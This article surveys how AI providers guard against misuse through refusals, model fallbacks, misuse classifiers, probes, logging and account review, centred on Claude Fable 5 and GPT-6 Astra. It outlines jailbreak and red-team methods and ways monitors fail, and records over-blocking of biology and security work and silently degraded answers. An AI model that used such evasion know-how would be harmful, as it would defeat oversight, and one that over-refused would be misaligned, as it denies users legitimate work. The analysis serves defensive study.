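# Visible refusals and invisible monitoring as safeguards against AI misuse

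## What the safeguards are and who can see them

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies run large AI models on their own computers and let customers use them through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). Most customers want help with ordinary work, but some want help with fraud, breaking into computer systems, or biological and chemical weapons, which are the cases the companies plan for most carefully. The companies use the term "safeguards" for their measures against such misuse.

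When a visible safeguard acts, the provider tells the user immediately, through a refusal (a reply in which the model or the system declines the request), a warning, or an announced fallback to a less capable model. An invisible safeguard acts without telling the user at the time, as when a system flags a conversation or stores it for later study. Providers use both. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports that its members typically layer several measures.

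### One request, from prompt to account review

Suppose someone pastes a mail server's code into a model and asks it to find security flaws and write a short program proving that any flaw it finds is real. A company's security engineer deciding what to fix first and an intruder trying to break in could send this same request, word for word.

The text first goes through a classifier, a model or component that scores text or internal activity for signs of misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes a fast first classifier that checks only whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The mail-server request plainly does, so the system marks it for closer inspection without showing the user anything at this stage.

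Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, can stop the request at this point. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. The user then sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. Users who have turned off automatic switching see the conversation pause instead. Programmers using the API get a machine-readable stop reason, and the request goes to another model only if they have set up a fallback.

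If the request gets through, the model's training shapes whether it answers in full, answers in part, or refuses. For example, in an April 2026 post on community safety, OpenAI describes training its models to discuss violence for educational or preventive purposes while leaving out operational detail. A partial answer to the mail-server request might explain the flaw and offer a patch, but not include a demonstration program.

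Whether the model refuses depends heavily on who is asking. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests for this sort of demonstration program under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. OpenAI also applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it rates as higher-risk. Users see the refusal but won't necessarily learn about the rating behind it.

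For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs a check while the model writes. Classifiers read the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. If these suggest that harmful content is coming, the system holds back the text while a second check examines it, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. The user sees the text stall and, according to OpenAI's help pages, may see a notice, which can range from a line about additional safety checks to "This content can't be shown". OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that such a notice doesn't by itself mean the company has found a violation.

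The next safeguard is the log entry, which the user does not see being made. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period for prompts and outputs on its most capable models. The rule applies even to business customers who had zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider does not keep a customer's conversations. Anthropic's reason is that some attacks show up only across many requests. For consumer accounts, once an automated system has flagged a chat as a violation, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* allows the text to be kept for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven.

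What a provider logs affects what users see. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes additional blocking of individual requests for API customers with zero data retention. This makes sense because a provider that can't review requests later has more reason to block them immediately.

The entry may be reviewed later. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, scores each customer's pattern of use by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the behaviour looks intentional. One mail-server request would barely change the score, but dozens aimed at different companies' servers might. An AI model typically does the first review, and authorised employees check the cases where its result is too uncertain. Microsoft emails the customer only after these steps confirm abuse above a threshold.

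The last step is action on the account. The actions OpenAI lists are extra monitoring, a more restrictive configuration, an invitation to apply for trusted access, loss of some capabilities, suspension and a ban. The user will notice some of these at once but may never notice extra monitoring. OpenAI's developer guide *Safety checks* describes what typically happens to organisations that repeatedly send high-risk requests. They receive an error and a warning email, then lose access to the model if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days.

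When a developer builds an app on OpenAI's models, the developer holds the account, but other people use the app. The developer can attach a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user, so that OpenAI can block one person without blocking the rest of the organisation. Without it, a block may affect the whole organisation, and end users may see only that the app has stopped working.

### Four questions about visibility

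As the mail-server request shows, "visible" can mean at least four things, and a safeguard can be visible in one sense but not in another.

Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all state publicly that they monitor use, but a user who has not read those statements may not know that the safeguard exists.

Users usually know a safeguard's rule only in outline. Anthropic publishes the topics that trigger a fallback on Fable 5, and Microsoft publishes the factors in its abuse score, but users can't tell from these lists exactly what will trigger either safeguard. Some of this vagueness is deliberate. OpenAI, for example, keeps a fuller internal safeguards report and leaves out of the public summary whatever might help an attacker.

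Does the provider tell them when it fires? This question alone separates visible from invisible safeguards as defined above.

Outsiders can usually inspect the safeguards only by invitation. OpenAI gave four private firms a testing interface that showed which stage of the system had blocked them, which is more than ordinary product access offers. The firms worked as a red team, attacking the safeguards so that weaknesses could be measured and fixed. They looked for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should block, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the company's safeguards and judged them extremely strong. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* goes further, recommending that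 developers write out their case that the safeguards are sufficient, give it to third parties to criticise, and publish a version with sensitive parts removed.

The general public can see totals for enforcement actions. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts from January to June 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. Those bans cover every kind of violation, including breaches of the policy on supported regions, so the totals give little indication of how much dangerous misuse the monitoring caught.

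Four awkward cases come out like this:

| Case | Does the user know it exists? | Do they know its rule? | Do they get notice when it fires? | Can an outsider inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A backend classifier blocks a request and shows a notice | Yes | In outline | Yes | By invitation |
| A usage policy announces monitoring, but the system flags people silently | Yes, if they read the policy | In outline | No | By invitation; the provider may publish totals |
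| The system silently weakens an answer | Only if the provider discloses it somewhere | Rarely in any detail | No | With difficulty, since the result looks like an ordinary poor answer |
| A warning appears and nothing follows | Yes | Often | Yes | The warning, yes; the missing follow-up, only with internal records |

The first case is a visible safeguard even though users can't see its mechanism at work. The second and third are both invisible. Users under announced monitoring could have learned of it beforehand, and they still get the model's real answer. Hidden degradation deliberately weakens the answer without telling the user, who has no reason to suspect it. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard of this kind for requests about building advanced AI models. Simon Willison, in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, drew attention to the passage describing it in the model's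 319-page system card, and Anthropic made the safeguard visible after an outcry.

In practice, warnings usually leave open whether any consequence will follow. A warning from OpenAI does not by itself restrict the account, though continued violations may lead to restrictions. If no consequence ever followed, users would still see the warning, but it would deter only those who believed it.

### What a safeguard can do, and how to score it

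*Preventing AI Misuse*, Ben Clifford's GPT-4-era overview for policymakers, separates preventive techniques from monitoring, which lets a developer respond after a first attempt. Safeguards can be divided further into four functions. They can prevent misuse by keeping harmful help from reaching the user, or deter it by leading someone to give up or never start. They can also detect attempts and alert the provider, or support a response by supplying what the provider needs to ban an account, repair a weakness or, in severe cases, go to the police.

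One measure often does several of these jobs. Blocking the mail-server request prevents misuse, the notice may deter it, and the record of the block helps detect it. But a silent flag on an answer the user has already received prevents nothing in that conversation, and it achieves nothing later unless someone acts on it. Logs are useful mainly for the third and fourth jobs. The Frontier Model Forum values them because they let developers find patterns that real-time systems missed and work out why a classifier missed them.

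A safeguard's recall is the share of real misuse that it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless activity that it wrongly flags. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, measured something close to both for OpenAI. With safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the test requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%. These were test questions, not real attempts at misuse, but safeguards that catch more misuse often flag more harmless activity too.

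Developers choose how many harmless requests to block in order to catch more harmful ones. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this extra blocking a safety margin. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the model launched with almost all biology questions blocked, because the company judged that missing a real weapons project would do far more harm than annoying biologists. An update in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing.

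Precision is the share of flags that are real misuse. Unlike the false-positive rate, it depends on the base rate, meaning how common misuse is in all traffic. When misuse is very rare, most flags can be mistakes even if the classifier has a low false-positive rate. SecureBio's percentages therefore don't show what share of the people GPT-6 Astra refuses in practice mean harm.

### Who the safeguards are up against

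A safeguard's recall also depends on who is trying to misuse the model. The AI Security Institute advises developers to state which threat actors they have in mind when setting requirements for a safeguard. OpenAI's threat models range from novices and lone individuals to expert teams and state programmes. Four broad kinds of misuser cover most of that range.

Curious users want to see what the model will say and do not plan to use it. Opportunistic users would accept harmful help, such as with a scam, if it were easy to get, but are not strongly committed to their aim. Determined novices have a fixed harmful aim and keep trying, but lack the skill to carry it out alone. Organised criminal or state-backed groups have expertise, money, many accounts and other tools.

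Novices and groups call for different defences. For biological weapons, OpenAI worries less about a single answer slipping past one layer of safeguards, because it hypothesises that a novice would need repeated, tailored help over many steps and that refusals, blocks and bans can wear them down. Each new attempt is also another chance to notice them. A group can spread its work out. OpenAI's cybersecurity threat model includes attackers who combine individually permissible steps across sessions and accounts, and attackers who take over a trusted user's account. Checks on single messages are poorly suited to catching either.

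The safeguards described so far run on the provider's computers, so any user can avoid them by downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer has released the trained parameters, and running it on their own machine. Clifford explained that a user can then often disable filters by changing a few lines of code, and that nobody can reliably oversee what happens next. The downloaded model keeps its trained refusals, but Clifford cites a study that undid them in several of Meta's Llama models for under $200. Developers of open-weight models can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that users can put it back through further training or by pasting it into the prompt.

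## Refusals and fallbacks: what a blocked user is told

Developers train refusals into the model, while fallbacks come from separate software on the provider's computers. Someone using a hosted model can encounter both.

### How a model learns to refuse

In the simplest kind of refusal training, a developer shows the model many requests paired with good replies, which are answers to harmless requests and apologetic refusals of harmful ones. Training adjusts the model's parameters until it produces similar replies to new requests. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

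*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI taught its reasoning models o1 and o3 to apply a written policy. OpenAI attached the relevant safety rules to each training request and told a model to consult them before replying. A second model filtered out the unsafe replies. OpenAI then removed the rules from the requests and trained on the remaining replies, so that the finished model would apply the rules even when they weren't in the prompt.

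This still left o3 to either comply or refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge remotely. The model answered one in full and refused the other, although only the wording differed. Such dual-use requests, where the same answer could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose, are common in biology and cybersecurity.

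OpenAI's alternative, safe-completions, moves the judgement from the request to the answer. The company introduced it with GPT-5 in August 2025. Training examples now include full answers to harmless requests, general guidance without operational detail on restricted topics, and refusals that give a short reason and suggest alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, each reply gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

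*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose a user asks a model to find flaws in a mail server's code and write a program that exploits them. OpenAI multiplies each reply's safety score (*s*) by its helpfulness score (*h*) to get a reward. With invented scores, a complete attack program might get *s* = 0 and *h* = 1, for a reward of 0. A bare apology, with *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.1, gets 0.1. An explanation of the flaw with a patch might get *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.7, for a reward of 0.7, so training favours that reply. If OpenAI added the scores instead, the attack program would get 1, almost as much as the apology's 1.1.

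Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear reason for refusing or a safer way to reach the user's goal. OpenAI also changed the test in its policy on wrongdoing from whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for it to whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to harm. Someone who asks how car thieves work can now get a broad overview of well-known methods. Intent still matters, so a user who announces a plan to blow up a building gets a refusal even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

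OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, with four replies to each. GPT-5 Thinking's rate of safe replies was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. Because those models differ in many other ways, the company also trained two models that differed only in the safety method. In that comparison, safe-completions improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on malicious ones, apart from a small drop on those about illegal activity.

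The unsafe replies also became less dangerous. On a separate set of 620 biology-related prompts, an AI grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy broadly agreed with the automated results. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% for the matched refusal-trained model, and more often judged the safe-completion model's replies to be the more helpful ones.

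In the matched comparison, helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point on a four-point scale. That gain is less impressive than it looks, because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark, so adding some safety advice raises the score almost by definition. The safety results are more informative, but OpenAI graded each reply separately, so they don't measure what a patient user could assemble from dozens of partial answers.

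Other researchers are working on the refusals themselves. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, aims to make refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing which requests a model refuses.

### Four things a blocked user may see

A user who gets a flat refusal learns only that the request failed. When o3 apologised for not helping with the pyrotechnics question, it gave no reason. An honest user can't tell from such a reply whether the problem was the topic, a phrase or something about their account.

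A partial answer gives a blocked user something to work with, but it needs to state what it leaves out. In its reply to the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 first declines to give specific figures, then points to safety standards and offers to draft a checklist for suppliers. Without the opening refusal, a user might think the general advice was the best the model could do, and the safeguard would be invisible to them.

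With an announced fallback, a less capable model attempts the whole request. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it argued that this is a far better experience than an outright refusal. But according to Anthropic's help page, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and switching back can trigger another fallback because the original request is still in the conversation. Editing the earlier message often helps. The weaker model may also block the request, since it has its own safeguards.

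The protection a fallback gives depends on what the weaker model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September update, reports that the cyber classifiers fired consistently across its tests of hacking ability. Claude Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests, so Fable 5.1 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on these tests. The fallback therefore withholds what the newer model would add, but a misuser can still get whatever harmful help Opus 4.8 would give.

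Developers who build software on a model need the reason for a block in a form their program can read. Anthropic's API returns the stop reason for a blocked request with HTTP status code 200, which normally means success, so a program that checks only for errors could mistake the block for a finished answer. The developer also decides what the app's users see, so even a clear reason from the provider may never reach the person who typed the request.

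Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It applies to requests involving biology, the development of advanced AI models, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs to copy its abilities. Anthropic says its false-positive rates are lowest in these categories. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at this stage.

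### What a refusal achieves, and what it leaves undone

A refusal withholds the model's help immediately. It doesn't require the user's name, payment details or past conversations, so it can work on a new customer's first message or on an account with zero data retention. Account-level monitoring, by contrast, needs a history of the account's activity.

The user also knows that something went wrong and can rephrase or complain. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi reproduces Anthropic's instructions for reporting a mistaken block: a feedback command in its coding tool, a thumbs-down on the fallback, or an appeal form. These reports can help Anthropic find its classifiers' mistakes.

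A refusal doesn't identify the user. Unless the provider also keeps a record and acts on it, the same person can try again with different wording or another account, knowing which attempt failed. In the statement that thezvi quotes, Anthropic concedes that visible safeguards are easier to work around and says that keeping them robust will mean more false positives until its classifiers improve.

A blocked user can also turn to another model. Anthropic hired a firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, and the firm spent roughly 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. Anthropic reports that the firm never got a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, the safeguards limited what Fable 5.1 contributed, but the firm still got a working exploit by using a less capable model for the critical steps. Anthropic expects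 that less capable models could produce comparable results without Fable 5.1's help.

### Claude Fable 5 and the cost of caution

Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. For Fable 5's launch in June 2026, it extended the block to most of biology and chemistry, partly because it worried about well-funded groups and partly because the model had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did. This ability is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

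Early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions. Anthropic could still be blocking nearly every biologist, because most people use the model for something else. If 2% of sessions were about biology, Anthropic could send all of them to the weaker model and still keep the overall fallback rate well below 5%.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5's over-blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, told CSO, a security news outlet, that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the announced filters "quite sensitive" and potentially frustrating, but accepted Anthropic's right to use them.

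At launch, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic expected fallbacks on harmless requests to decline over time. In cybersecurity, however, the blocks initially became broader. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone.

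Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had found in its own tests that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The new classifier therefore inconvenienced honest programmers to withhold help that, in this case, a misuser could have got elsewhere.

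Some users concluded that the model itself had got worse. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), an outside benchmarking firm took about a day to show that the parameters hadn't changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

In August, Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate blocked from allowed content, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments and retrained the classifier on new data based on the revised rules. Questions about lab results, symptoms and biology coursework should cause far fewer fallbacks as a result. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

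The 85% cut that Anthropic reported covers only biology fallbacks. Developers whose fallbacks came mostly from cybersecurity checks would have seen a much smaller drop in total fallbacks. For example, if biology caused one in ten fallbacks on a coding product, the update would reduce that product's total by 8.5%.

The effect on harmful requests is less clear. Anthropic reports checking that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but the announcement gives no recall figure for either version. Greater accuracy or greater leniency would each reduce fallbacks, and the 85% figure doesn't show how much of the change came from each.

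Anthropic published more evidence about the cybersecurity changes in Fable 5.1. This version lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code, so it can now answer the first half of the mail-server request. It still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to work without the source code.

In Anthropic's main test of harmful cyber requests, Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top of the scale for recall, the share of harmful requests caught. The company also took a sample of real cyber-related traffic and had an AI grader pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 had, though more than Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5, however, also missed some of the harmful searches in compiled programs. These tests measured coverage, not how well the classifiers withstand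 deliberate attempts to evade them.

Fable 5.1 still blocks some harmless work. paddo points to a 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The two models have the same parameters, and the gap comes from cyber safeguards triggering on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

The current version, Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November and keeps strong safeguards in both fields. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations doing beneficial security or biomedical work to the company's recently expanded verification programmes, where they can apply for Mythos. This may help professionals whom the safeguards would otherwise block, but they have to prove who they are.

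### Why a refusal rate can't show protection

Suppose a provider receives a million requests, including 100 real attempts at misuse, and blocks 10,000 requests. Its refusal rate is 1% whether it blocked 90 of the misuse attempts or none.

Developers therefore need separate tests for harmful and harmless requests. The harmless set measures over-refusal, which is refusing requests the model should have answered. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic ran both kinds of test across 16 policy areas and seven languages. It tested each model through the API without a system prompt (the standing instructions a provider or developer places before a conversation), and again with the system prompt it uses on Claude.ai.

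| Model | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, Claude.ai | Harmful requests handled safely, API | Harmful requests handled safely, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

Models that refused more harmless requests were not consistently safer. On the API, Fable 5.1 refused the fewest harmless requests and did worst on the harmful ones. But on Claude.ai, Sonnet 5 refused harmless requests more than four times as often as Fable 5.1 and still gave harmful replies slightly more often, at 0.80% against 0.47%.

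Some of the harmful replies contained a refusal. In one drug-related test, Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for injection but then described how to make injecting safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flagged such replies for their procedural detail, even though many discouraged drug use. Someone counting refusals might have recorded the same reply as a success.

The 0% over-refusal rate also does not describe what a virologist would experience on Fable 5.1, because Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, including the classifiers that cause the biology and cybersecurity fallbacks.

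## Classifiers: detecting misuse in a single conversation

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes the company's main misuse classifiers as versions of Claude that have been either prompted or given extra training to detect misuse. Several can run at once during a conversation, each checking for a different kind of harm. A classifier produces a score instead of a reply, and Anthropic decides what happens when the score is high.

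### From written rules to a score

Anthropic published its basic method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., January 2025). The method starts with a constitution, a written list of allowed and blocked content like the one Anthropic later rewrote for Fable 5's biology classifier. In the chemical-weapons version, the blocked list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry and naming common medications, which helps keep the classifier from flagging all chemistry.

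A language model without refusal training then writes requests that fit each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removes examples in which the first one refused anyway. The researchers expand the remaining set by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting examples in the style of known jailbreaks. They also have a model invent new attacks, and they add ordinary harmless requests collected from contractors.

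The researchers use this material to train an input classifier, which reads the user's prompt, and an output classifier, which reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. Training penalises the difference between each estimate and the label on the whole answer. By the later stages of training, the score at any point is the highest reached so far, because a decision to cut off an answer is final.

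The last step is to choose a threshold, the score above which the system acts. A lower threshold flags more misuse but also more honest users. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks without raising the refusal rate on a public collection of multi-turn chats by more than 0.5 percentage points. They set looser limits for two other sets of harmless requests.

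### What the 2025 tests measured

Anthropic first tested a prototype designed to detect misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, one that works for nearly any request, and offered up to $15,000 for a successful report. About 183 of them actively participated, spending an estimated total of 3,200 to 7,400 hours. None of the 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six questions.

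That prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a real product. Anthropic therefore built a second system from smaller models, with a longer list of allowed content and new thresholds. This system covered only chemical weapons. It blocked 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts unlike those used in training, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

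The thousands of red-team hours and the 0.38% come from different systems, though they are often quoted together. Software assembled the attacks on the second system in advance, so no one seeking a bounty was adapting attacks to its defences.

The researchers also tested different combinations of safeguards on a sample of the participants' prompts. A model with no refusal training gave a harmful answer about 16% of the time, and refusal training lowered this only to about 14%. An input classifier brought it down to 2%, and adding the output classifier brought it to 0.5%, so the classifiers accounted for most of the reduction on these prompts.

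A classifier can also fail because of how the company connects it to the rest of the system. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A larger gap came to light in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company's biological-weapons classifiers had not been running on its contractors' exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026, so their recall on that traffic was zero, regardless of how well they had done in tests.

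### A cheap check first, a costly one if needed

Further attacks on the 2025 design exposed a weakness in using two separate classifiers. In some jailbreaks, the prompt and the answer each looked harmless on their own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with its prompt.

Someone who gets past the safeguards with such an attack may also get worse help from the model. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 49% under one attack of this general kind and 32.3% under another. The gap between the two suggests that someone could find an attack that lowers the model's performance less.

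The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the pair it replaced. To save money, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of it to check all traffic and pass on only the suspicious cases, about 10%. The smaller classifier can wrongly flag honest users' requests fairly often, since those requests are then checked again rather than refused. Because it ran on all traffic, it accounted for about 77% of the system's cost.

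The researchers then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. A probe takes the activations that the main model has already computed while writing, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results, without reading the text itself. In the researchers' example, which is based on Google's Gemma models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

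A probe is trained on labels that each cover a whole exchange, but it has to score every token. An answer that turns harmful halfway through may begin just like a harmless one, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give most weight in training to the tokens that the probe already scores as more likely to be harmful, so the opening counts for little. They also average the score over 16 tokens so that a single odd word doesn't trigger a flag.

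In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The system then combines the two raw scores:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Suppose the threshold is 0 and the probe gives the mail-server request a score of 2 because it mentions an exploit. If the second classifier reads the exchange as routine security work and gives it −3, the final score is −0.25 and the answer goes through. (These scores are invented.)

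The researchers compared four designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team attempts | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
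| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and hard to dispute, but the gain in robustness from the last step is less certain. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, but the same number of attempts would have found only one or two at the rate for the design above it. They found no universal jailbreak. The paid participants also found none for the third design, although experts outside the bounty programme later found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

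Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older figure is a share of conversations and the newer one is a share of individual requests. Their version of the 2025 design refused 0.073% of requests, so the like-for-like fall in the refusal rate is about a third.

### Blocking on the score, or only recording it

The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment. During December 2025, Anthropic ran the new system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and recorded which requests it would have refused, without letting it refuse any. The classifier and threshold were those of a visible safeguard, but users could not notice them that month.

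A provider can use any classifier for visible refusals or invisible monitoring. Anthropic's help pages list detection models that flag content, filters that may block a reply when those models flag something, and "enhanced" filters that are temporarily more sensitive for users who repeatedly break the rules. A provider could also attach several actions to one score, for example by storing conversations that score above 0.5, sending those above 0.8 for review and blocking those above 0.95.

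Since a block shows a misuser which attempt failed, silent flagging suits a classifier that is good but easy to get around with practice.

### Commercial filters compared with general models

Companies that build products on someone else's model can buy or download a ready-made filter. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested five of these filters, including products from Nvidia and Meta, with a benchmark called BELLS. The benchmark has 990 plain prompts, ranging from harmless to harmful across 11 categories, and more than 5,000 versions disguised with jailbreak techniques. For comparison, they also asked general-purpose models whether each prompt was harmful.

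The paper's summary table seems to have its two detection columns swapped. Lakera's score for disguised prompts, for example, is exactly the average of its scores for direct requests in the more detailed breakdown. With the columns the other way round, some of the results are:

| System | Direct harmful requests caught | Disguised requests caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
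| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| NeMo (Nvidia) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LangKit | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

LLM Guard caught about 80% of the disguised requests and almost none of the direct ones. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that filters like this respond to the form of a known jailbreak and largely ignore what the person is asking for. NeMo did much better on direct requests, but it works by sending the prompt to GPT-3.5, so it is a general model with careful instructions.

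The ranking is out of date, since all of these models are old. GPT-4 also helped label the prompts, which may have inflated its score even though the researchers kept a separate set for testing it. They tested only single prompts, without responses or longer conversations, and had no access to AI companies' in-house monitoring. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers came out too late for the study and weren't publicly available. Still, the main finding fits the results of Sharma and colleagues, who trained classifiers of five sizes and found that the larger ones were consistently harder to get past.

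BELLS also found that models sometimes answer prompts that they classify as harmful when asked separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered about 30% of such prompts, and Mistral Large answered more than half. A provider could catch some of these prompts by asking the model, after it has answered, whether the prompt was harmful.

### Claude rates its own conversations

Since June 2026, Anthropic has had Claude assess its own conversations for misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short hidden instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the user made a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation. The user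 sees neither the instruction nor the assessment, and the assessment isn't included in the conversation Claude reads on the next turn.

Asking the same model takes little extra computation because it has already processed the whole conversation to write its reply, and the computer keeps the intermediate results in memory. A separate classifier would have to read everything from the beginning. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, an assessment takes about ten tokens and adds less than 2% to the computation.

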